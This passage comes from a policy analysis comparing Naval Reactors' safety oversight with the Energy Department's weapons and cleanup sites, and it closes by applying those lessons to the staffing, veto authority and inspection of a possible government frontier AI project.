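Storm Kauffman, the naval program's director of reactor safety, pointed out that some past and present Safety Board members and staff had worked in the program. Some of them had helped write the board's 1996 report on the Energy Department's shortage of technical staff. The board's vice chairman, A. J. Eggenberger, had spent 12 years as a contractor to the program and recalled that work had finished on time and "generally under budget." These connections gave the board detailed knowledge of Naval Reactors, but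 may also have inclined it to judge the program favorably.

Kent Fortenberry, who questioned the naval officials for the board, asked why sending so many decisions to headquarters did not create a huge bottleneck. Kauffman replied that the staff dealt with urgent problems first and could order a cautious temporary measure while they studied a permanent one. Earlier that year, for example, they had spent about 36 hours on a fault in an electrical circuit, restricted how crews could operate the plant, and then worked overtime on a permanent repair.

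Beckett added that headquarters discouraged requests for waivers, which he called "an anathema," and usually refused to consider them. If a requirement turned out to be too narrow, the staff generally rewrote it for everyone. Rewriting requirements reduces waiver requests, but it depends on engineers who understand the original requirement well enough to change it safely.

Naval site representatives could also stop work they considered unsafe. If a representative ordered a training reactor shut down, it could not restart until the director had heard what went wrong and approved the remedy. Kauffman said this happened very rarely, because the sites usually stopped the work themselves first.

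### The board's recommendation and its scorecard

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2004-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2004) advised the department to learn from the "good organizational and safety practices championed by the Naval Reactors Program." The board had no power to forbid delegation, but it wanted the department to show first that field offices had the technical skill to oversee the work and that every level of the department could still audit it. It also asked for a central technical authority over safety requirements and waivers, continued safety research, and an unbroken line of responsibility from the secretary to the sites.

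The board believed the early steps of the department's plan might already have done some harm. At Rocky Flats, which was closing, a glovebox had caught fire after employees used a generic procedure instead of one designed for the hazards of that job. NNSA had begun cutting its safety staff at headquarters before its field organizations had developed equivalent skills.

That December, Matthews and colleagues published the assessment behind the recommendation. They listed 68 attributes that an organization in charge of hazardous nuclear work should have, and rated the department on each.

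| Area | Substantially met | Partially met | Needs improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety attitude | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Technical excellence | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Operational excellence | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Safety resources | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Performance assurance | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **5** | **32** | **31** |

The department did best on written rules. Its technical limits for operating facilities were clear, and its requirements for quality assurance and radiation protection were strict. It also substantially met three other attributes: a solid scientific foundation, the right of any worker to stop unsafe work, and the freedom of people at the scene to make decisions in an emergency.

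The department did worst on staffing and on checking the work. The attributes that needed improvement included recruiting and keeping technical staff, continuity among key technical officials, central approval of departures from standards, independent oversight, and resolving problems quickly. Naval Reactors was known for nearly all of these. The board found most of the 68 attributes in the department's directives, though the directives often covered them only superficially, so the department had been better at writing down good practices than at following them.

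The ratings were judgments, and the board cared more about the overall pattern than about any single rating. It drew up the list after the hearings, so department officials had no chance to address every item there. The board also did not publish ratings of Naval Reactors on the same items. Strict ratings might have revealed weaknesses there too, so the scorecard cannot be used to measure how much the two systems differed. But NNSA's own review of the *Columbia* accident had also concluded that NNSA had technical and organizational problems similar to NASA's.

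### The central technical authorities

The department accepted the recommendation in July 2004. Its record of what followed, *Recommendation 2004-1, Oversight of Complex, High-Hazard Nuclear Operations*, lists dozens of letters about new policies, training programs and quality assurance plans. In April 2005 the department defined the role of the central technical authorities, the officials who must now agree to some safety exemptions. NNSA reported that its authority was fully in place in January 2007, and the rest of the department followed that October.

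These posts were probably the most direct copy of a naval practice in any of the reforms, although the board changed the design. Matthews and colleagues wanted officials who outranked the heads of the weapons and cleanup programs to set and enforce safety requirements, so that nobody responsible for production would also control the safety rules. Naval Reactors gives its director both responsibilities, so the board's design was closer to the Navy's SUBSAFE program, which separates them.

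To make the new authority effective, the board's specialists had also suggested that senior managers with safety responsibilities have relevant technical degrees and serve for at least five years. They wanted career nuclear safety officers, with their own expert staff, to review the hiring of technical specialists. The department's chronicle mentions training for managers and a search for highly qualified specialists in fields such as criticality safety, but does not mention five-year terms.

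The board closed the recommendation on May 1, 2014. The department had sent its latest report on safety research, one of the last remaining commitments, two months earlier, which may explain the timing. The board still had questions about federal oversight, and in the same letter it gave the department six months to report on whether its staff could oversee high-hazard work and how the department judged the effectiveness of that oversight. The department replied almost eight months later.

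The board had good reason to ask, because Los Alamos had paused its plutonium work in 2013 and the waste drum had burst less than three months before the board's letter. The central technical authorities had been in place for years by then. They could refuse requests for exemptions, but they had no comparable control over the everyday decisions that led to these two failures.

### The "failed" NNSA experiment

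The Augustine-Mies panel presented its interim findings in March 2014, while the board's recommendation was still open. Norman Augustine told a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee that the experiment of making NNSA semi-autonomous had, in practice, "failed." His co-chairman, Admiral Richard Mies, said semi-autonomy might have made matters worse, because NNSA and the department now had duplicate offices with conflicting authority.

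The panel's evidence was mostly about management. Augustine said that NNSA had agreed with the Defense Department on a plan for future warheads, then announced within a month that it could not carry out the plan. Representative Trent Franks of Arizona added that NNSA had spent about $1 billion on a plutonium building in New Mexico and over $1.2 billion on a uranium building in Tennessee without constructing either.

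Mies also described the 2012 break-in at Y-12 by a nun and two other protesters. Frequent false alarms had made the guards complacent, but none of the roughly 100 people overseeing the contractor had got the problem fixed. Inspectors had earlier even described Y-12 as a model of good security. Evidently, the number of overseers mattered less than whether anyone recognized the problem and acted on it.

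Augustine praised Naval Reactors' performance in the same testimony, although it was part of the agency whose structure he said had failed. The two judgments are consistent because Naval Reactors already had its own leadership, staff and legal powers when it entered NNSA, and it kept them. Its success shows that an office can work well inside NNSA, but not that NNSA's semi-autonomy produced the good results.

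Mies later qualified the verdict, saying that NNSA was "a failed experiment in governance reform" but not a total failure in its operations, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. The panel agreed that the country's nuclear weapons were still safe and reliable. Augustine considered reorganization the easy part of the solution because he thought the main problems were cultural.

The panel's final report, in November 2014, nevertheless proposed a large reorganization. It made 19 major recommendations, according to *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (Mies 2016). *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE* (Jacobson 2014) reported that the panel wanted to end NNSA's separate status and make it an office fully inside the department, with the secretary clearly in charge. The head of the new office would borrow specialists from the department's support offices but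 select, supervise and evaluate them. This would have given the weapons program something like the naval director's control over staff, without the legal separation that had encouraged duplication.

### The National Academies' reviews

When the National Academies reviewed progress in 2020, Congress had not enacted the panel's proposals on NNSA's status and overlapping staffs. The department had made some changes without legislation. In 2016 the secretary issued a policy that made the managers in charge of the work responsible for weighing its safety, security and environmental risks together. Support offices were supposed to help those managers decide and to stop acting as separate centers of power.

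In their first review, in 2018, the National Academies saw promise in several of NNSA's reforms but concluded that the reforms lacked an adequate foundation of strategic thinking. Two years later the National Academies were "cautiously optimistic." Officials described better relations between NNSA and the department, and the reviewers heard nothing to suggest that the department was depriving NNSA's managers of their formal authority.

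NNSA officials still complained to the reviewers that the department's finance office delayed or refused requests to move money without a clear reason. Other officials defended these restrictions as a necessary part of the office's job. One NNSA official also thought that some of the department's nuclear safety auditors did not know enough about the material they were reviewing, or insisted on procedure when safety was not obviously at risk.

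The reviewers recommended leaving NNSA's legal relationship with the Energy Department unchanged. They saw no clear benefit in making NNSA an independent agency or moving it to the Defense Department, and in 2020 the secretary of energy and the head of NNSA both told Congress that they wanted it to stay where it was. The advice was sensible if the main problems were unclear roles and poor working relationships. But the reviewers relied heavily on interviews with people inside the system, and better relations did not prevent the large construction overruns that GAO reported in 2026.

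### Which parts traveled

Inspections, written requirements and new posts were the easiest parts of the naval system to copy, because an energy secretary could create them by order. They also had some value without the rest of the system. The tiger teams found real faults, and the central technical authorities gave someone outside the weapons and cleanup programs a formal right to refuse certain requests.

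Technical staff were much harder to supply. GAO identified the shortage in 1990, the Safety Board made a formal recommendation about it in 1993, and the board's scorecard still listed it in 2004. According to a 2014 article in Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, NNSA's federal workforce lacked experience in managing projects and skill in integrating complex systems. After so many warnings, it is unlikely that the shortage persisted because officials were unaware of it.

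Naval Reactors built its staff slowly. Kauffman told the Safety Board that it tended to hire people directly out of college so that it could train them from the start to be questioning and skeptical. Headquarters staff, including naval officers, wore civilian clothes so that a junior expert could argue with a captain without rank deciding the matter. Another agency could adopt the dress rule in a day, but would need many years to develop a generation of managers who had begun their careers this way.

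The engineers at naval headquarters who set the requirements also took part in the audits, and their place in the organization may matter more than their exact number. Beckett told the board that only about half the people at headquarters were technical staff, well below other estimates from the time, though he may have counted differently.

The attempts to copy naval methods also left out authority, and the Safety Board and the Augustine-Mies panel disagreed about whether the people responsible for production should have it. At Naval Reactors they do, which is acceptable only because the director and his advisers are technical experts. The department could give its managers the same authority, as it did in 2016, without giving them equivalent expertise.

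These cases do not prove that the whole naval system would fail at the weapons sites, because nobody tried to adopt all of it there. The cases are also few and overlapping, and the reformers may have chosen the features that were quickest to adopt. Beckett himself warned the board that the program's lessons "may not transfer" to organizations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience.

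The most recent changes at the cleanup sites repeat the risk the board identified in 2004, because Environmental Management expects to leave more of the checking to contractors while it has far fewer people to oversee them.

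## Whether the work itself explains the difference

Beckett warned that naval lessons might not transfer to organizations with different missions. This suggests a rival explanation for the contrast, which is that the naval sites may have a better safety record mainly because their work is easier to do safely. If so, Naval Reactors' methods deserve less credit, and copying them would help less than the reformers hoped.

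### How different the missions are

Naval Reactors makes one family of products, ship reactors, for one customer, the Navy. Crews live close to those reactors for months at a time, which gives the Navy an unusually strong interest in reactor safety. In 1991, GAO found that Bettis and Knolls each remained responsible for the reactors it had designed, so engineers had a good chance of learning quickly when one of their parts failed at sea.

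The naval sites also leave some of the most hazardous steps to other sites. Y-12 processes the uranium for naval fuel. In 1991 the naval facility in Idaho only prepared used fuel for reprocessing, and a separate Energy Department plant nearby recovered the uranium chemically. Hanford polluted its surroundings with the same general kind of chemistry. Part of the naval program's pollution therefore appears in the records of other sites.

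The weapons sites combine open-ended research, plutonium chemistry, factory production and cleanup. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no crew reports the weapons' faults. The oldest plants were built in a rush during World War II. According to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*, by early 1946 the graphite cores of Hanford's three reactors were swelling and bending the tubes that held the uranium and carried cooling water. In March the Army put one reactor on standby and cut the power of the other two to make them last longer. At Los Alamos, so many experienced people had left that the Army concluded the laboratory could not keep its plutonium bombs ready for use. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited these problems.

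If the work explains the difference, Naval Reactors should do worse on messier work, and other overseers should do well on simpler work. There are examples of both.

However, having customers whose lives depend on the product does not ensure strict standards. The crew of *Thresher* depended on the submarine's pipe joints as much as on its reactor, but the Navy enforced strict standards only for the reactor. Until 1978, Knolls also buried solvents, which the fleet had no way to notice. Feedback from ships helps explain why naval reactors are good, but not how carefully a laboratory handles waste.

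Naval Reactors' narrow mission is also partly a choice. In 2019, for example, it agreed to give demolition work to Environmental Management instead of building up its own demolition staff.

### The same companies under both overseers

Three large companies have worked for Naval Reactors and at the weapons sites. If good contractors were the main reason for the naval record, these companies should have done well in both places.

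| Company | Naval work | Weapons work | Events at the weapons sites in those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | Knolls, 1946 to 1993 | Hanford, 1946 to the mid-1960s | Green Run release, 1949 |
| Westinghouse | Bettis, 1949 to 1999 | Hanford, 1987 to 1996; Savannah River, from 1989 | Long delays in restarting reactors; tritium leak, 1991 |
| Bechtel | Bettis from 1999; both laboratories, 2009 to 2018 | Partner at Los Alamos, 2006 to 2018 | Plutonium stoppage, 2013; waste drum accident, 2014 |

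General Electric even did both jobs under one contract. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, needed a company to replace DuPont at Hanford. General Electric agreed in a deal that included a new government-owned laboratory at Knolls, where it could develop atomic power. In 1951 the company and the Atomic Energy Commission extended the contract for both sites until June 1956, as Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951) reported.

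The Green Run was a deliberate military experiment, so it is weak evidence of General Electric's competence. The company had also taken over reactors that were already wearing out. Its early naval record was also flawed, since many people at the prototype reactors received high radiation doses in the 1960s. The comparison mainly shows that the same company could do very different work under the same contract.

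Westinghouse had run Bettis for 40 years when it took over Savannah River on April 1, 1989. Before the takeover, Westinghouse specialists from commercial and government reactor work spent five months assessing the site's three production reactors. In June 1989 the company proposed restarting K Reactor in September 1990 and the other two by March 1991, according to GAO. By February 1991 the Energy Department had postponed K Reactor's restart to that summer and another reactor's to early 1992, and it planned to keep the third shut down, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991).

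These delays are ambiguous, because a company with high standards might also take longer to restart an unsafe reactor. Westinghouse inherited plants that DuPont had built in the 1950s, and most of its employees there had worked for DuPont. It also did not get the kind of direction that Naval Reactors gave Bettis. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1990) advised the department to require a single plan from Westinghouse for changing the site's safety culture, with specific tasks, deadlines and measures of progress. GAO later closed the recommendation because the department had not carried it out.

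Bechtel offers the best comparison because it ran both naval laboratories from 2009 to 2018 while it was also a partner in the company that ran Los Alamos. During those years Los Alamos stopped most of its plutonium work and packed the drum that burst, and there is no public record of anything similar at Bettis or Knolls. But Bechtel shared control of Los Alamos with the University of California and two other companies, and the laboratory kept most of its existing staff.

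In all three comparisons, both the overseer and the work changed when a company moved from one system to the other, so the comparisons cannot show which change mattered more. They do make it unlikely that Naval Reactors succeeded mainly by hiring better companies.

### Reactors under different overseers

Savannah River in the 1980s provides stronger evidence that oversight mattered, because the work there also involved running reactors. Energy Department headquarters did not know about many of the 30 significant incidents on DuPont's list, while the director of Naval Reactors received reports about blown fuses. The age of the reactors does not explain this difference, since the naval prototypes also included reactors from the 1950s.

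The Savannah River reactors were much more powerful than the naval prototypes, and the weapons program depended on the tritium they made. These differences could explain why Savannah River had more serious incidents and why managers wanted to keep the reactors running. They do not explain why officials in Washington were so poorly informed, since a larger and more dangerous reactor is a reason to report more to headquarters.

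### The former plutonium buildings at Knolls

Knolls is a rare case of one site under two overseers. From February 1950 to October 1953, researchers there conducted laboratory-scale tests of ways to separate plutonium and uranium from irradiated material. Hanford and Savannah River later used the resulting processes. *Demolition Completion Report for SPRU Facility* (Duggan, 2020), written on behalf of the demolition contractor, describes what happened to the buildings afterward.

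Knolls turned part of the main building into offices and workshops. It also stored liquid waste from its other laboratories in the underground tanks until 1978, and put smaller amounts in them later. In 1983 a tank connected to the waste system overflowed into a tunnel. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, water seeped into other tunnels, a pump failed, and more tanks overflowed, leaving one tunnel highly contaminated. Demolition crews later found water in all the underground vaults. The tanks still held about 9,600 gallons of radioactive sludge.

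Naval Reactors' field office was responsible for the buildings until it transferred them to another Energy Department office in November 2008 and April 2009. The overflows are therefore evidence for the rival explanation. Naval Reactors ran its prototypes without damaging their fuel, but it had repeated trouble with old waste pipes and tanks at the same laboratory where it designed reactors.

The new overseer, Environmental Management, soon had a more public failure. On September 29, 2010, employees of its contractor, URS, were cutting up parts of a waste evaporator outdoors. As they stopped for lunch, a radiation monitor sounded an alarm, and a technician found contamination on the boots of four equipment operators. Two air samplers at the edge of the work area also showed high readings. Knolls then surveyed its own property and found contamination on the ground and some roofs.

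Tests of more than 100 Knolls workers found no detectable radioactive material in their bodies. But the Department of Energy's *Type B Accident Investigation of the September 29, 2010, Radiological Contamination Event* (2010) acknowledged that the project did not fully understand the extent of the release for several days. A tropical storm made things worse by dropping more than seven inches of rain. Water flowing out of the basement had about 100 times the radioactivity allowed in discharges from the site's treatment system, although surveys found no raised readings beyond an area already marked as contaminated.

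The department's investigators concluded that URS had not fully understood or controlled the hazard, and blamed it for starting work without making sure that conditions in the building were suitable. Work resumed only after the company had built enclosures with filtered ventilation over both buildings. The company also collected more than 300 samples to find out what was inside, and finished the demolition in 2018. Weapons Complex Monitor's *AECOM Starts Demolition of SPRU Building G2* reported that the contract's maximum value had grown from $67 million to $145.8 million.

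It would be unfair to conclude from this that Naval Reactors oversaw these buildings better, because it left most of the demolition to its successor, and demolition disturbs contamination that can otherwise stay in place for decades. A naval reviewer might well have asked what was in the evaporator before anyone cut it open, but nobody can know, because Naval Reactors did not attempt the same work.

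Environmental Management has had mixed results with similar buildings elsewhere. *Demolition of Hanford's 232-Z Waste Incineration Facility* (Lloyd, Zinsli and colleagues, 2007) describes how Hanford's contractor used tight controls to demolish a plutonium-contaminated building in the open air, close to three buildings still in use. In December 2017 a different Hanford contractor spread contamination while demolishing the site's Plutonium Finishing Plant. The contractor's managers had relied too heavily on monitors that gave almost immediate readings of airborne radioactivity, according to *CH2M Cites Root Causes of Hanford Radioactive Contamination Spread* (Weapons Complex Monitor, 2018). The overseer and the type of work were similar in both cases, so a contractor's preparation must also matter.

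The department seems to do better when it dismantles reactors. Environmental Management removed the *Nautilus* prototype for a fraction of the naval estimate. Decades earlier, the department dismantled Shippingport, a Pennsylvania power reactor that Naval Reactors had developed. The Naval Reactors Historical Association cites utility representatives who thought the project showed that a plant could be decommissioned on time and within budget. These successes concern cost and schedule more than safety, but they fit the idea that plutonium buildings are harder to deal with than reactors.

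### The Office of Science

The Energy Department's Office of Science pays for basic research at laboratories such as Argonne and Fermilab in Illinois. Like the weapons sites, these laboratories are run by contractors and overseen by field offices and a headquarters in Washington. By 2009, when GAO took it off its High Risk List, the office had improved without a powerful director on an eight-year term or naval-style technical control.

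The year before, GAO had reviewed 42 of the office's projects from fiscal years 2003 through 2007. Of the 27 completed projects, 24 met their original cost targets and 21 finished on time. GAO counted a project as meeting its target if it was less than 10 percent over. It collected the figures directly from the laboratories because it did not fully trust the department's database.

Leaders of the Office of Science made clear that asking for more money was usually not an option. When a fusion experiment at Princeton was heading for a 91 percent overrun, the under secretary asked an advisory committee whether to continue it. The office also reviewed its projects far more often than the department required. Department rules called for one or two internal reviews over a project's life, but some projects had as many as 17. A review panel could include up to 30 experts, many from laboratories not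 involved in the project.

Naval Reactors took nearly the opposite approach to its spent fuel facility, relying on its own close supervision instead of outside reviewers. The Office of Science's much better construction record suggests that frequent independent reviews may control costs better than naval methods do, and that the department's contracting system does not make large overruns inevitable.

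But the office also succeeded for other reasons. Its 42 projects cost about $3.9 billion altogether, or a little over $90 million each, while the naval facility alone will cost $4.5 billion. Size clearly matters, because GAO also removed the smaller projects of NNSA and Environmental Management from the High Risk List in 2013. The Office of Science also didn't have to build plutonium factories, and it sometimes met its targets by building less. At Oak Ridge, a project to build a powerful neutron source paid for five scientific instruments instead of the ten originally planned, and the department's inspector general disagreed with the office about whether this had compromised the project's goals.

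GAO recommended that the department consider frequent reviews for other offices, and reported that the department added new review requirements to its project management order in November 2010. Results at the largest projects remained poor. GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*, part of the 2015 High Risk List update, reported that a waste-processing plant at Savannah River was $1.9 billion over its 2001 estimate and 12 years late. That project began long before the new rules, so it is not a fair test of them, but it suggests that reviews alone cannot quickly rescue a project already in trouble.

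The Office of Science comparison helps explain cost overruns, but it cannot show whether naval methods prevented nuclear accidents, because none of this evidence is about safety.

### Good design or good luck

Two schools of thought about accidents lead to different readings of the naval record. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that their parts can interact in unexpected ways, and "tightly coupled," so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. On this view, a long record without accidents may owe a good deal to luck.

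High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers that worked safely despite the danger. They concluded that certain habits, such as backing up important functions and constantly looking for errors, could make catastrophes much less likely. Matthews and colleagues presented Naval Reactors as an example. But the research began with organizations that were already successful, and some that failed may have had the same habits.

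Perrow's theory would predict trouble at the naval sites as well as at the weapons sites, because a reactor is complex and tightly coupled. The naval program has had no catastrophe, but Matthews and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the weapons complex had also operated for 60 years without a major catastrophic accident. They considered the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats the closest it had come. If avoiding a catastrophe proved good design, the weapons sites would deserve some of the same credit.

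Small events are better evidence than catastrophes because there are many more of them. Nine prototypes could have avoided fuel damage by luck, but decades of low radiation doses are hard to explain that way. The dose records suggest that the naval program controlled its daily work well. They cannot show how it would cope with a rare, unforeseen combination of faults.

Normal accident theory also does not fit some of the worst failures at the weapons sites well. The leak from Hanford's tank T-106 and the 2003 plutonium-238 release at Los Alamos both developed slowly, so officials had plenty of time to act. Difficult work created the hazards, but better oversight could have prevented much of the harm.

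The sociologist Scott Snook's idea of "practical drift" may be more useful here. Safety rules are often written for the worst case, but most days are uneventful, so employees gradually adopt shortcuts that seem sensible until something unusual happens. The naval program has drifted too, as the exam cheating at Charleston showed. But drift is probably easier to notice when people repeat the same reactor tasks every day than when a laboratory keeps changing its experiments.

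### Ranking the proposed causes

The work probably explains most of the difference in radiation doses and old contamination. Oversight better explains the cases where people at a weapons site had a warning and nobody acted on it. The table rates how well the evidence supports each proposed cause of the naval sites' better nuclear safety record. It leaves out construction, where Naval Reactors did not do better.

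| Proposed cause | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Less hazardous work, with fuel sealed inside reactors | Strong | Plutonium work accounts for much of the dose at Los Alamos. Naval Reactors also had spills when it looked after old waste systems at Knolls. |
| Prompt reporting and correction of small faults | Moderate | Savannah River's reactors had serious incidents that headquarters did not know about, and several other weapons-site failures developed slowly. But no weapons site has tried the full naval system. |
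| Requirements that only technical experts can relax | Moderate | *Thresher* had strict and loose standards on the same ship, but it is only one case. |
| Government engineers who can judge the contractor's work | Moderate | Reviewers found a shortage of them at the weapons sites for decades. Nobody has separated its effect from that of the harder work. |
| Newer plants, without a wartime legacy | Moderate | Hanford's reactors were wearing out by 1946. Age matters less for recent failures such as the 2014 drum, which resulted from a bad choice of absorbent. |
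| A customer that lives with the product | Weak | It helps explain good reactors, but the same customer accepted bad pipe joints on *Thresher* and could not see how the laboratories handled waste. |
| A director with a long term | Weak | It gives the director a reason to think ahead, but Naval Reactors has had long-serving directors for almost its entire history, so there is little to compare. |
| Better contractors | Weak | General Electric, Westinghouse and Bechtel all worked in both systems. |
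| Fixed fees | Weak | They remove one reason to hide faults, but nobody has shown that they reduce accidents. |
| Luck | Weak | It could explain the absence of a severe reactor accident, but not decades of low doses. |

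## What an AI project could reproduce

Less hazardous work best explains the naval sites' safety record, and no other program can copy that. But a government could try to copy Naval Reactors' prompt reporting of faults, its requirements that only technical experts can relax, and its use of government engineers who can judge a contractor's work. It could try these, for example, in a public AI project, in which one or more governments hired private laboratories to build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day.

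### Proposals for a public AI project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists about how the US government could build AI that far exceeds humans at every task. It concludes that if one department oversaw the project, the Energy Department would probably have to do it. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists consulted doubted that the government could run the work day to day, because the field moves too fast. Harris and Harris therefore proposed limiting the government to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, headquarters makes all major technical decisions.

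*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), a self-described work in progress, outlines a multinational version. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few countries essential for making computer chips, such as Japan and the Netherlands. They would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and would ban training frontier models outside the project.

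*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a partnership between companies and a US-led group of allied governments, and argues that companies would join willingly only if they could profit. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

Other writers would leave AI development to companies. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that corporations with shareholders around the world build AGI under rules set by governments. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central control altogether.

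The Energy Department already works with AI companies through the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the partners. But companies led only 19 of the 278 projects in the program's first round of awards, while universities led 168, according to Skinner (2026). The Hamiltonian Journal observed that the program has no mechanism for bringing in the private laboratories' large-scale development. The program is therefore not yet the kind of public AI project these writers have in mind.

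These plans mostly take the Manhattan Project or Intelsat, an international satellite organization, as their precedents. *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, published in War on the Rocks, comes closest to a naval model. It proposes an equivalent of Naval Reactors for the Navy's own AI. No published plan appears to apply the naval system to private AI laboratories working as contractors, so the analysis that follows is original.

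### Technical staff

The US government's main body for testing advanced AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small center in the Commerce Department formerly called the AI Safety Institute. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

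If each expert cost $250,000 a year including overhead, these budgets would let CAISSI employ at most 40 people and the British institute about 320, with nothing left for computing. A body with the British institute's budget could match the 246 positions in Naval Reactors' Energy Department budget, but CAISSI could not.

At Naval Reactors' ratio of roughly one official per 33 laboratory employees, a project with 10,000 contractor employees would need about 300 officials. That may be too few, because AI now does some of the work at AI laboratories, so each employee can produce more for officials to check. People at leading laboratories told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI had written as much as half of their laboratory's code. Officials could also use AI to check the work.

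Congress could quickly give CAISSI an adequate budget. Ten times its current funding would be $100 million a year, less than a twentieth of Naval Reactors' Energy Department appropriation. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

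Keeping people may be harder. Naval Reactors had one director for its first 34 years. In April 2026 the center hired a director who lost the job within days. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the center still had only an acting director, who also ran its parent institute.

The government also has to compete for staff with the companies it would oversee. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies. Naval Reactors largely avoided this problem by hiring new graduates and training them itself. An AI project could do the same, but once graduates were good enough to judge a frontier laboratory's work, the laboratories would probably offer them better pay.

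An AI project could avoid civil service pay scales by putting its experts outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center under the Commerce Department, the same type of institution as Los Alamos. This could make hiring easier, but the experts would work for another contractor, and the weapons sites were short of expert federal officials.

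Naval Reactors' section heads had long experience in one program, which a new AI project could not buy even with a generous budget. The project could hire experienced people from AI companies, as long as they gave up their shares and did not expect to return soon. But it would take years to build a staff that remembered why each requirement existed and had seen the results of earlier exceptions.

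### Authority to refuse

The director of Naval Reactors can refuse a laboratory's request without asking anyone else. In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would give the government a much narrower power over AI companies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

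The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) noted that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the companies' models. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

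Anthropic's draft would put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that a catastrophe was close, and a failed safety test would rarely be enough. In the naval program, the laboratory has to show that a departure from a requirement is acceptable.

This comparison is partly unfair to the draft, which is meant for companies that sell their own products, while the naval director is a customer refusing work that the government is paying for. A public AI project could reserve the same right in its contracts, and would then not need a judge's permission to reject a model it had ordered.

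That right would cover only work done under the contract. The government owns the naval sites, but an AI company would probably use its own or rented computers, and could apply the same research to a commercial product. If the project refused a model, the company might release a closely related one. Forethought's plan reduces this risk by giving the project ownership of the models and other intellectual property it produces. A less ambitious contract could require contractors to get the project's approval for any model they derived from the project's work.

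The US government stopped two models in June 2026 without Anthropic's bill or a contract of this kind. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company obeyed but disputed the reason (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a Commerce Department review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

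This episode shows that officials can act quickly when they find a legal tool that fits. But they used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and applied them only after the models were public. An overseer modeled on Naval Reactors would have examined the safeguards before release, under requirements the company already knew.

The order also helps explain why Anthropic wanted a court involved. Hashim, who strongly criticized the draft, saw it as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch." The critics and the company may both have a point, because a court that must find an imminent catastrophe would probably act too late, while officials with broad discretion and little expertise could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. The naval director's veto is easier to accept because the director has a large technical staff.

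CAISSI also lacks a single line of authority. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In October the administration was planning to have three of the center's senior officials report to those two. This arrangement looks more like the divided oversight of the weapons sites than like Naval Reactors, though some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the center more money and attention.

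Congress could give a public AI project a clearer structure by copying parts of the 1982 executive order: a single director with a required technical background, an eight-year term and direct access to cabinet members. Its current AI bills deal mainly with regulating companies instead. Besides Anthropic's draft, they include the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would hold independent evaluators to stricter standards. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing a Senate bill.

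### Government representatives inside the laboratories

Naval Reactors stations its own staff in its laboratories to watch the daily work, but the US government's access to AI laboratories is mostly voluntary and mostly concerns finished or nearly finished models. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

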